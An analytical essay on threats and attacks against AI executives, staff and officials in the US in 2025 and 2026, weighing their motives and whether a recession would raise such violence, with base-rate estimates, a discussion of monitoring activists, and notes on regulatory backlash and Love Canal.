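Between November 2025 and July 2026, several people in the United States threatened or attacked people connected with AI. Unemployment was below 5 per cent throughout, so these cases show how much hostility exists without a slump. The motives matter because a recession is more likely to encourage violence driven by economic grievances than violence with other causes.

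### The OpenAI lockdown of November 2025

Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members expect AI that surpasses humans to kill everyone. They have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* describes how one of the group's founders turned against its commitment to nonviolence. Weiss-Blatt is a severe critic of the group, but the main facts come from Stop AI's own public statement.

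In November 2025, according to that statement, Sam Kirchner assaulted a Stop AI member who refused to give him access to the group's money. He also renounced nonviolence, and the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company staff. The group kept the money from him, expelled him and told the police. He accepted responsibility when members met him later that day, and they did not think he was an immediate danger.

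On 21 November, when Kirchner was due in court, members found his home unlocked and empty and warned the big AI companies. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told employees to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. No attack took place that day. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner for missing the hearing, and police were still looking for him in early December.

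### The shooting and the firebombing of April 2026

Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, had supported a data centre in his district. In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers" under the doormat.

Four days later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate, and security staff put the fire out. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) describes the case against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, and that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either place.

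Police say he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He had also emailed a version to his former college.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries between five and 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. California charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*).

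His lawyers say the state has overcharged him. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his public defender calls the attack "a property crime at best". By July she was saying he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis would allow him to seek treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing that at the time. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

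Police have also looked into whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who phoned his hotel on his behalf (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's home. They booked the pair for negligent discharge of a firearm, and OpenAI told Fox News that the shooting had no connection to Altman. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) called it the second security incident at the property in three days. A count of attacks based on headlines would probably include the shooting by mistake.

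### Threats to Anthropic's staff

On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's building in San Francisco carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in July, describes it from records of the incident.

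In the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to mutilate its employees' children as "punishment" for a theft he accused the company of committing. San Francisco police also responded to several other threats against people who worked for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Lin (2026) reports in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. That figure should be read with some caution, because a company that hires people to look for threats will find more of them. Anthropic also began routinely reporting threats to police forces around the country, so recorded threats could increase even if the number of angry people did not. The starting number matters too, since a rise from 10 threats to 70 would mean something very different from a rise from 1,000 to 7,000.

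### What the attackers said they wanted

| Date | Target | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI staff | Fear of human extinction |
| 6 April 2026 | Ron Gibson, Indianapolis councillor | Opposition to a data centre |
| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman and OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of human extinction (the defence cites psychosis) |
| 15 April 2026 | An Anthropic executive | Unclear, since the man said he was giving a warning |
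| April 2026 | Children of Anthropic staff | Personal grievance over an alleged theft |

The evidence for fear of extinction as a motive is strongest in the two OpenAI cases. Kirchner had said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was the same as allowing the murder of everyone on earth. Abrams reports that Moreno-Gama said in a podcast interview before the attack that AI would probably end the human race. If he was psychotic at the time, illness may explain why he acted, but his belief about AI still explains why he chose Altman.

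The evidence of motive in Gibson's case is a three-word note, which could have come from a neighbour worried about electricity bills or from someone who objects to AI altogether.

Some violence comes from wider ideologies. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Abrams, separates extremists whose whole aim is to destroy AI or industrial society from those who add hostility to technology to another cause. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", belongs to the first group. He sent bombs to scientists and airline executives for 17 years because he believed that industrial society was a disaster for humanity. The second group includes eco-fascists, who combine racism with environmentalism, and some anarchists. None of the people in the table is known to have belonged to such a movement.

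Abrams also includes the Zizians, a cult-like group. Police have linked its members to six deaths. The group's leader, Ziz LaSota, came to believe that AI threatened humanity and that violence to stop it was justified. But the dead included a Border Patrol agent and a California landlord, so the killings are poor evidence of violence against the AI industry.

### Does any of this fit the argument about hard times?

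None of these cases fits the economic explanation well. Nobody in the table is reported to have acted because of a lost job, and the belief that AI will soon kill everyone would be just as frightening in a strong economy.

Gibson's case comes closest, since much of the opposition to data centres is about the cost of living. A recession could strengthen or weaken that opposition. Higher bills would hurt more when people have less money, but a town with high unemployment might welcome the construction work.

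People's stated motives may not fully explain their actions. Kirchner, who had worked as an electrical technician and a delivery driver, spent four months in a homeless shelter. Hardship may have made him more desperate, but he seems to have entered the shelter after moving to San Francisco, so his activism may have made him poor. He did not blame AI for his poverty in any of the statements Weiss-Blatt collected.

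A recession could still make a difference. The studies of bad harvests found that persecution also occurred in ordinary years but became more common in bad ones. If there were five cases of threats or violence against people linked to AI in an ordinary year and a slump raised the risk by half, we would expect seven or eight the next year, but chance alone could easily produce that increase. The record of these cases is far too short to detect an effect of the size found in medieval Europe.

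GNET cites a survey that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Very few people who say violence can be justified ever commit any. The association also doesn't show that fear of technology causes this support, because people who distrust every institution might report both.

### Who is exposed

Chief executives get the most attention, and Moreno-Gama's document also named investors, but guards dealt with the danger in April. They put out the fire at Altman's gate, confronted the man outside OpenAI's headquarters and handled the visitor in Anthropic's lobby. Companies often hire guards through contractors, so some of the people most exposed may not work for an AI company.

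Ordinary employees are exposed because strangers can recognise them, so OpenAI told its staff to hide their badges. Some of the angriest language is aimed at the people who do the technical work. In September 2024 Guido Reichstadter, another Stop AI organiser, wrote that if people treated AI developers according to the danger they posed, many "would have a bullet put through their head". The threat to employees' children endangered people who had no part in the work.

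Local officials have less protection than executives, and anyone can read a council's votes online, so threats against officials don't necessarily come from local people. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that some of the most threatening language online appears when local authorities are deciding on new data centres. Clara Broekaert, a Soufan Center analyst, says threats against data centres and the people involved with them have increased since early 2024 and more often name the officials who approve projects, according to the Miami Herald.

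People who campaign for AI safety are also at risk. The only person Kirchner is known to have assaulted was a fellow member of Stop AI. The group's Twitter account also called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer". Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. Radicals can be especially hostile to people who share their fears but want to work with AI companies.

### Do apocalyptic warnings lead to violence?

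Weiss-Blatt argues that someone who believes a company is about to kill eight billion people may think that stopping it is worth going to prison or attacking its staff. Kirchner reasoned this way at least about punishment, saying in a 2024 podcast that a criminal record did not matter if everyone was going to be dead soon. Abrams makes a similar case from the study of religious extremism, where the belief that the world is ending makes people more willing to take risks and set aside ordinary moral rules.

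Fear of extinction alone, however, is a very poor guide to who is dangerous. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38 per cent of Americans, or roughly 100 million adults, were very concerned about human survival. Two of the people known to have acted on such a fear appear in the table. Weiss-Blatt's claim is more plausible for the much smaller number who are certain that extinction is only a few years away and who spend their time with others who agree. Stop AI had about 20 active members, one of whom threatened violence, but one case in one small group is not enough to estimate a rate.

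The other side of the dispute points out that peaceful groups can restrain their members. Stop AI noticed that Kirchner had changed, expelled him and warned the police and the companies. Moreno-Gama had no comparable group around him. Authorities linked him to the Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Ground News' *Man Accused of Molotov Cocktail Attack on Sam Altman Held* notes that PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he was not an official member. An organisation has little influence over a stranger who reads its messages.

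On this view, suppressing peaceful protest would be more dangerous than permitting frightening speech, because it would leave angry people with fewer lawful ways to act and break up the groups most likely to notice when someone becomes dangerous. Such groups are an imperfect restraint, since Stop AI misjudged how dangerous Kirchner was and its other founder had written about shooting developers.

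Much of the disagreement comes from treating all alarming language alike. A scientist who says that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is making a forecast. It may be wrong, but people need to hear it if it is right. Reichstadter's remark about bullets was a judgement that particular people deserve to die. A movement can reject that kind of language without hiding what its members believe about the risk.

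AI companies are in a weak position to ask for calm. After the attack, Altman published a blog post that called for less heated rhetoric but conceded that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist (2026). He suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker, published earlier that week, may have played a role. The timing makes this unlikely, because Moreno-Gama had checked into his San Francisco hotel by 6 April, the Monday of that week, and had talked about extinction before he travelled.

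If warnings of extinction radicalise people, warnings from AI companies' own staff should too, and they carry more authority. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The head of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who still worked there, agreed that AI could kill humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics see such warnings as hypocrisy or marketing, because the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up the technology. Axios adds that company staff see new models first, so they may be warning about progress the public has not yet seen.

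Executives have also forecast mass job losses. Dario Amodei, for example, has warned that AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs. These forecasts do not seem to have motivated any of the known attackers, but they are more relevant to a recession than warnings about extinction, which can make an attack seem like self-defence at any time. Forecasts of job losses give people little reason to attack anyone while most of them are in work, but in a slump they would give people someone to blame. Calmer language about extinction would therefore do little to reduce this danger.

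### Guards and their costs

Anthropic spent $2.75 million on protecting Amodei in 2025, more than four times his salary. Lin, who took the figure from documents the company filed before selling shares to the public, adds that it is a fraction of what Meta spends on Mark Zuckerberg. Mother Jones (2026) cites research by the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that the tenth of companies that spend most on security average $1.2 million a year on full-time guards, armoured vehicles and intelligence about threats. Anthropic spent more than double that average.

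All of that spending on Amodei came before the April 2026 attacks. OpenAI was advertising four corporate security jobs the day after the firebombing, including a risk analyst and security leaders for its data centres. Councils rarely have the money for such security, so attackers deterred by executives' guards could target councillors instead.

### Monitoring protesters

Companies also pay for early warning. According to an Anthropic representative, an alert service called Samdesk noticed in 2025 that a protest in a city an executive was visiting would start earlier than planned. With about an hour's notice, the company took the executive by another route. The American Prospect, a political magazine that reported the episode, says organisers had moved the protest because of a permit problem, so they were evidently trying to hold it legally.

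A company does protesters no harm by using information about a protest to avoid the crowd, but people dispute what else it does with that information. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 2026) describes a broader system under development. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) reports that the company's security strategy treats activism as a potential threat, and describes the company's aim as acting on threats early while keeping the public's trust.

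There is a good case for some monitoring, because the threats are real and Moreno-Gama had talked to journalists about his beliefs before he travelled. A company that ignored a specific threat against its staff would be negligent.

Opinions are a poor way to predict violence because so few people are violent. Suppose a system monitors 100,000 people who post angry messages about AI, and five of them are dangerous. Even if it catches four of the five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 200 of the people it flags would be dangerous. If a company passed all those names to the police, nearly everyone on the list would be there for expressing a lawful opinion.

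A system that looked only for specific threats, such as a stated intention to hurt a named person, would flag far fewer people than one that tracks opinions. It would miss attackers who said nothing in advance, but a system that tracks opinions would have difficulty identifying them too.

Soon after the firebombing, Mother Jones raised a related worry that OpenAI could use the attack to justify a wide surveillance programme. The magazine noted that OpenAI sells technology suited to surveillance and had signed a contract with the Pentagon in February.

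Governments can also blur the line between protest and violence. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said his office would treat the Altman case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. That label would be much harder to defend for people who block a door, as Stop AI did, than for a man accused of trying to kill someone.

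Monitoring activists could also make companies less safe by discouraging the people best placed to warn them. OpenAI learned about Kirchner partly because Stop AI contacted the companies it was campaigning against. Activists who think a company's security team is keeping files on them may hesitate to warn it, especially if they fear that reporting one member will bring the police to the others.

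## When unease would escalate: conditions, warning signs and a worked estimate

The attacks of April 2026 happened while unemployment was low, so they are weak evidence of what a severe downturn would do. The studies of harvests, recessions and machine-breaking are more useful, and suggest six conditions under which hardship is most likely to turn into hostility towards people linked to AI. Researchers could measure most of these conditions now.

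### Six conditions for escalation

Job losses are most dangerous when they are sudden, large and concentrated in one place. People who lose income slowly have time to retrain or move, and people whose neighbours still have jobs have few people to protest with. Weinberg, who heads the search company DuckDuckGo, points out in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* that strikes in Hollywood, car plants and docks, several of them partly about automation, happened too far apart to become one movement.

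Layoff notices are a good measure because they give a date and a place. More than 4,000 American workers were due to lose their jobs in December 2026, according to the notices collected in *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026). Around half worked for one company, Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream, including 448 in the small Californian city of Tulare. Losses like that can hurt a town badly while barely changing the national figures. Blumenfeld reports that Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. But with national unemployment at 4 per cent, few places meet this condition.

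People must also believe that AI caused their losses, whether or not it did. Pollsters could measure this by asking people who have lost jobs what they blame. The closest available figures are high. CFi.CN reports that employers gave AI as the reason for 21 per cent of the job cuts they announced between January and November. In an August survey cited by Berkowitz, more than a quarter of young American adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

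That answer needn't be an exaggeration. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts since 2023, or about one for every 1,600 Americans. If everyone knew 500 people and the job losses were spread evenly across the country, about 27 per cent of Americans would know someone who lost their job in these cuts. A fairly small number of layoffs can therefore lead a large part of the public to believe that people are losing their jobs to AI.

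Angry people also need a visible target. AI chief executives are already famous and data centres are easy to see, but ordinary engineers and researchers are much less visible. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building more data centres, and even more oppose one in their own community, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Researchers could measure how visible people linked to AI are by asking the public to name an AI executive, or by counting how often threats name individuals.

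Hostility spreads faster when leaders gain by naming a target, and counting the speeches and campaign advertisements that name one would show how many leaders do this. In the United States, Democratic politicians currently have more to gain, since 63 per cent of their supporters call AI bad for society. Republican supporters are split, with 51 per cent calling it good and 47 per cent bad, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In Britain, *Artificial Debates* describes two groups of voters, together 45 per cent of the population, who are overwhelmingly worried about AI and would join a movement against it if a politician offered one.

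A few people may turn to violence if they think courts, elections and regulators cannot help them. Opinion polls can measure that belief, but whether complaints succeed also matters. Opponents of data centres have often won, and about six in ten Americans expected the 2026 election to be fair. Confidence in regulation is much lower. *Artificial Debates* reports that 85 per cent of British adults want stronger laws on AI and only 10 per cent are confident in voluntary guidelines. Executives who call AI inevitable may make people feel more powerless, because campaigning against something inevitable seems pointless.

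Weak protection makes attacks easier. AI executives are well guarded, but their protection has gaps. Ellis and colleagues report that the man who got into Anthropic's lobby in April followed an employee who had just swiped a badge. Researchers could compare how many threats police investigate against executives and against local officials without guards, but nobody seems to publish these figures.

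By late 2026, people linked to AI were visible and many Americans already connected AI with lost jobs. The main missing condition for escalation was a large, sudden loss of work.

### Warning signs

Attacks are too rare to give much warning, so anyone watching for escalation should look at things that happen more often. These changes would be worrying:

- Within a few months, employers in one area announce cuts equal to 2 per cent or more of local jobs and give AI as the reason.
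- Public expectations about AI and jobs get much worse. Axios publishes a monthly index that subtracts the share of negative answers from the share of positive ones. In October, the score for whether AI will create jobs was −30.4.
- Politicians move from blaming companies or policies to blaming a type of person, such as "AI engineers".
- Governments take away councils' power to refuse data centres, or ignore local votes against them.
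- Threats shift from famous executives towards junior staff, their families and local officials.

The 2 per cent threshold is a judgement, since nobody has studied how many layoffs it would take for unease to escalate. Agreeing on thresholds before a recession begins would still help, because afterwards people will be able to interpret events to fit what they already believed about a backlash. If unemployment among office workers rose by three percentage points and none of these signs appeared, that would be good evidence against the argument.

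### Three downturns and whom people would blame

#### AI replaces workers

Weinberg raises the possibility that AI could replace workers faster than employers create other jobs, so that unemployment rises while the economy keeps growing. This would be easy to misread because economists usually look for falling output when deciding whether a country is in recession. AI companies' profits might also rise as people lost their jobs, making it obvious who had gained.

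AI's makers would probably get more blame in this downturn than in the others. Much of it would be fair, though employers that chose to cut staff and governments that failed to help the workers who lost their jobs would deserve some too. This prediction is uncertain, because many workers whose jobs were at risk from industrial robots voted for parties that campaigned against immigration. But some AI makers have told the public that their products could soon eliminate half of all junior office jobs, and robot makers made no such prediction.

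The speed of the losses would matter a great deal. Eleven forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 6 per cent chance that employment in American finance, insurance and professional services would fall by more than 1 per cent in any single month before 2030. That is a small group, and the question does not cover slower declines. A fall of half a per cent every month for two years would remove about 11 per cent of these jobs without meeting the threshold.

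#### AI investment crashes

Investment in AI currently creates work. Rainey credits it with helping American factories add 13,000 jobs in November, when employers overall cut 6,000. If investors decided that AI companies would never earn enough to justify the spending, people who build data centres and make equipment for them would suffer first. Shareholders and lenders would lose money next, and some banks might need rescuing.

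A crash might ease the fear that AI is about to take everyone's job, because it would make that harder to believe. But anger at AI executives could grow, as anger at bankers did after 2008. A crash that spread to the banks would probably shift more votes than an ordinary recession.

Executives and investors who took reckless risks would deserve blame, but researchers who had warned that the spending was excessive would not. Councillors who gave large tax breaks to a half-built data centre might deserve criticism for a bad deal, but not for the recession.

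#### Something else causes the downturn

A war, a jump in oil prices or a property crash could cause a recession unrelated to AI. Past results suggest that voters would mostly blame the government and some would blame immigrants. Punishing AI developers for such a recession would be scapegoating.

Employers could make this more likely without meaning to. In the first 11 months of 2026, they attributed 142,393 of 692,510 job cuts to AI. If a recession tripled the total and employers kept blaming AI for the same share, the cuts attributed to AI would rise to about 427,000, even if the technology had not changed. Newspapers would report that AI layoffs had tripled, which would be accurate as a count of employers' announcements.

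#### Mixed causes

Most real downturns would have several causes, so it would help to compare AI's share of the blame with its share of the damage. Suppose a slump destroys two million jobs and economists estimate that AI caused 300,000 of those losses, or 15 per cent. If half the public named AI as the main cause, the blame would be well out of proportion, though AI's makers would still bear some responsibility.

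### An estimate for attacks

Nobody has enough data to forecast attacks on people linked to AI, but a worked example can show what the historical results would imply if they applied, and how hard it would be to tell whether they did. The example needs three assumptions.

1. In ordinary times, the United States has three serious attacks a year on people linked to AI. There were two between November 2025 and July 2026, the shooting at Ron Gibson's home and the firebombing of Sam Altman's. Two in nine months is 2.7 a year.
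2. A severe downturn multiplies the rate by between 1.5 and 2, the increases that researchers found after cold summers in Europe and extreme rainfall in Tanzania.
3. Attacks happen independently of one another. The yearly number then follows a Poisson distribution, a formula for how often rare, unconnected events occur.

A downturn would raise the average from three attacks a year to between 4.5 and 6, an increase of 1.5 to 3.

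In a Poisson distribution with an average of *m*, the chance of exactly *k* events is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!. With an average of three, the chances of zero, one, two, three, four and five attacks are about 5, 15, 22, 22, 17 and 10 per cent. These total roughly 92 per cent, leaving about 8 per cent for six or more.

| Effect of the downturn | Average attacks a year | Chance of six or more in a year |
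|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8% |
| Multiplies the rate by 1.25 | 3.75 | 18% |
| Multiplies the rate by 1.5 | 4.5 | 30% |
| Multiplies the rate by 2 | 6 | 55% |

So about one year in 12 would have at least six attacks even if nothing had changed. Over ten ordinary years, the chance of at least one such year is 58 per cent. If such a year fell during a recession, many people would blame the recession.

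A bad year would still be some evidence that the rate had doubled. Exactly six attacks in a year are about three times as likely at a rate of six a year as at a rate of three. Someone who thought there was a one-in-four chance that a downturn would double the rate should therefore raise that estimate only to about one in two after seeing six attacks.

More years of data would make a change easier to detect. Over a three-year slump, there would be nine attacks on average if the rate had not changed, and the chance of 15 or more would be only about 4 per cent. If the rate had doubled, that chance would be about 79 per cent, so researchers would probably notice. If the rate had risen by half, the chance would be only 38 per cent, and they would probably miss the change.

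All the assumptions are open to question. Two attacks are too few to give a reliable yearly rate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one attack every three years to nearly ten a year. The incidents also determined where the nine-month period starts and ends, which probably makes the estimate too high.

Attacks may not be independent either, since one attacker can inspire another. If copycats made the yearly numbers twice as variable as the Poisson formula assumes, six or more attacks would occur in about 14 per cent of ordinary years. A depression would be a much bigger shock than a cold summer, but nobody knows whether its effect would be bigger too.

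### What prediction markets suggest

In April 2026, traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, gave a 26 per cent chance of "yes" on the question *Will there be a terrorist attack against OpenAI before 2027?* An attack counted only if it was an organised operation with a stated intention to target OpenAI and it killed at least one person working for the company.

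This price looks much too high. A 26 per cent chance over the remaining eight and a half months implies a rate of about 0.4 such attacks a year. If there were three serious attacks a year on anyone linked to AI, about one in seven would have to be an organised, deadly attack on this one company. Neither of the two attacks in April killed anyone, and the man accused of attacking Altman's home seems to have acted alone. Few people traded in this market, and they had little to gain by correcting an unrealistic price.

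The estimate also depends heavily on how an attack is defined. A separate Manifold market on attacks against data centres counts only those with a realistic chance of seriously damaging the centre's ability to operate, so merely shooting at the building would not count, even if someone was injured. Under a similar rule for homes, the shooting at Gibson's house might not count as a serious attack, which would halve the baseline used here.

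### An estimate for political backlash

The political effects would probably be larger and much easier to see. The far right's gains after financial crises, of between 30 per cent and two-thirds depending on the calculation, give a rough guide. Applying them to opposition to AI is a guess, though one based on modern elections rather than medieval harvests.

In October, 17 per cent of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society. An increase of 30 per cent would take that share to about 22 per cent, and an increase of two-thirds would take it to about 28 per cent. If one in five of these people based their vote on the issue of AI, the share of voters who did so would rise from 3.4 per cent to between 4.4 and 5.7 per cent. No poll supports the one-in-five figure, but it seems modest.

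An extra one or two voters in every hundred could change the result of many elections, because many are closer than that and a candidate who takes a vote from an opponent gains two votes in the margin. Protests could have a further effect. Weinberg cites research in which a wave of liberal protests in a congressional district raised the Democratic candidate's vote share by 2 per cent and cut the Republican's by 6 per cent. Conservative protests had the same effect in reverse.

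Pollsters could detect a change of this size quickly. If one survey of 1,000 people put the strongly hostile share at 17 per cent and a second survey of the same size put it at 22 per cent, the difference would be too large to dismiss as chance, because sampling error alone rarely produces a gap of more than about 3.5 points.

Disputes over data centres would give another early measure. Opponents blocked or delayed 20 projects in the spring of 2025. A rise to 30 in three months would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, whereas a 50 per cent rise in attacks could go unnoticed for years. Researchers would need to track the share of proposed projects that opponents blocked or delayed, because companies would propose fewer data centres in a slump.

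### Hundreds of millions are uneasy and only a handful are violent

The base-rate objection is that unease can't explain violence, because very few uneasy people are violent. About 138 million American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, so three attacks a year would be one for every 46 million of them. Even twice as many attacks would be only one for every 23 million.

Violence is therefore unlikely to grow in proportion to unease, especially if attacks depend mainly on something rare, such as severe mental illness or total isolation.

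Opinions about violence itself are not a much better guide to who will commit it. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025* reports a survey of 8,248 people, in which 35.6 per cent thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims. That share had risen from 32.3 per cent a year earlier, but the share who were very willing to commit violence themselves had not changed. Results also depend heavily on the question asked. Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* reports that only 16 per cent told Gallup that violence for a political goal was "sometimes OK".

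Support for political violence fell in mid-2026, according to research listed in UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*. Threats against AI executives had been rising that year, so threats against a small group can rise even as national support for violence falls.

The estimate for attacks avoids part of this objection because it doesn't use the number of uneasy people. It starts with the number of attacks and scales it by how much hard times increased similar violence in the past. The same increase might not happen again, but the result is compatible with a large, peaceful population of uneasy people.

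A low rate of attacks can also be a serious danger to the people most exposed. If half of the three yearly attacks were aimed at the 50 best-known AI executives, each executive would have a 3 per cent chance of being attacked in a year, or 6 per cent if the rate doubled. The risk to an ordinary employee would be tiny. It makes sense to protect a few people well without treating everyone who dislikes AI as a suspect.

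### Can results from farming societies apply to welfare states?

The multipliers of 1.5 and 2 are probably too high for a modern country. A bad harvest in 1450 made nearly everyone in a town poorer and left some of them hungry. A recession that raises unemployment from 4 to 9 per cent puts about one worker in 20 out of work, and unemployment benefits replace part of the lost pay. Modern police forces are also stronger, and the link between cold weather and the persecution of Jews had disappeared by about 1600.

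Evidence from industrial economies supports a smaller figure. The more cautious estimates from the study of American layoff notices put the rise in hate crimes at no more than 5 per cent. If attacks on people linked to AI rose by that much, the yearly average would go from 3 to 3.15, an increase too small to detect.

There is only a weak basis for expecting modern societies to be more violent than medieval ones. Two arguments for it are reasonable, but nobody has measured the effects they describe. Few people today can walk to a crowd's target, but anyone can find an executive's address online and travel there. Benefits also do little for someone who thinks AI has made their profession worthless.

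This objection weakens the political estimate less, because the election results come from rich democracies, most of which had some form of welfare state after 1945.

### The problem of missing studies

Published research may exaggerate the effect of hard times, because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. Suppose 20 teams look for a link between recessions and attacks on a minority where none exists. On average, one of them will find a statistically significant result by chance. If that team publishes and the other 19 give up, readers will conclude that the link is real.

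Small studies add to the problem even when an effect exists. If the data are so noisy that only large estimates pass the usual statistical tests, published estimates will tend to be too large.

Several published studies found little or no link, such as the work on lynching in the 1930s and on hate crime in New York, so the literature isn't entirely one-sided. Still, it would be sensible to reduce the historical figures. Halving the 50 per cent increase found after cold summers gives a multiplier of 1.25, as does leaving out the expulsions from Spain and Portugal. With that multiplier, there would be fewer than four attacks a year on average and an 18 per cent chance of six or more in a year.

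### Could growth or cheap goods calm people down?

Some economists expect AI to make people richer overall. If it made legal advice, tutoring and medical care much cheaper, people might come to value it as they value electricity. According to ABC News, half of Americans already say AI is good for them personally, although 57 per cent call it bad for society.

But so far, expecting growth from AI hasn't made people view it favorably. The overall score in Axios' October index was negative, even though more people expected AI to speed up growth than did not. Prices are also still rising.

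The benefits and costs would also fall on different people. If AI saved 100 million households $100 a year and eliminated 100,000 jobs that each paid $60,000, the country would save $10 billion a year and lose $6 billion in wages. The people who lost their jobs would have much stronger reasons to campaign than the households, which would hardly notice the saving.

Jobs seem to calm people more than growth does. Weinberg describes how Americans feared automation in the early 1960s, during the recovery from a recession. Their fear led to a presidential commission, which recommended income guarantees, help with moving and government jobs. Unemployment then returned to normal fairly quickly, and what people had feared didn't happen. Unease about AI could fade in the same way if the people it replaced found comparable jobs within a year or so, but cheaper software would do little to reassure them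 if they didn't.

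## What a backlash would do to AI regulation and to AI companies

A political backlash against AI had begun by late 2026, although American unemployment was low. Dozens of towns had restricted data centres, and some states had passed laws on AI companies. A severe downturn would probably increase the demand for such laws. The benefit, if any, would depend on whether the laws reduced the harms people fear, and on whether companies responded by making AI safer or just by drawing less attention to themselves.

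### How alarm becomes law

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say they think this habit can spread alarm through a whole society, because each person who repeats a claim makes it more familiar to others, and therefore more believable.

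Suppose a company wants to build a data centre, and a resident says it will drain the town's wells. Her neighbour knows nothing about wells, assumes she has looked into it and repeats the claim. By the time a tenth person hears it, nine people seem to believe it, though none of them has checked. The claim would spread this way whether or not it was true. An engineer in the town has checked and thinks the wells are safe, but he keeps quiet at the public meeting because he doesn't want to seem to be on the company's side.

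Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They might be campaigners, journalists, officials or companies, and they work by keeping vivid examples in the news. They often do good, because a cascade can force a government to deal with a problem it has ignored for years.

Frightening risks also make people less sensitive to the odds. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people read a vivid account of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water. They were willing to pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger. If people think about AI in the same way, a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe could create as much demand for a law as a 10 per cent chance. For a danger as bad as human extinction, though, demanding action at 1 per cent may be reasonable.

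### Love Canal and the law that followed

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls in New York State. It covered the waste with earth and sold the land to the local school board for $1. The site became a school and a playground, surrounded by more than 200 houses. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed.

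Tests found low levels of cancer-causing chemicals in nearby basements. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 1978 that the levels were not dangerous, but the local newspaper was printing alarming stories. A resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door with a petition. The health department released test results without explaining what the numbers meant, which frightened people more. In August the state's health commissioner advised pregnant women and children under two to leave, and the other residents asked why it was safe for them to stay. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close fight for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

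Later studies reported high rates of miscarriage and chromosome damage among residents. Newspapers and television spread these findings across the country before other scientists discredited them. In May 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law that year to clean up abandoned waste sites, at a planned cost of $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion, or almost $1 billion a year.

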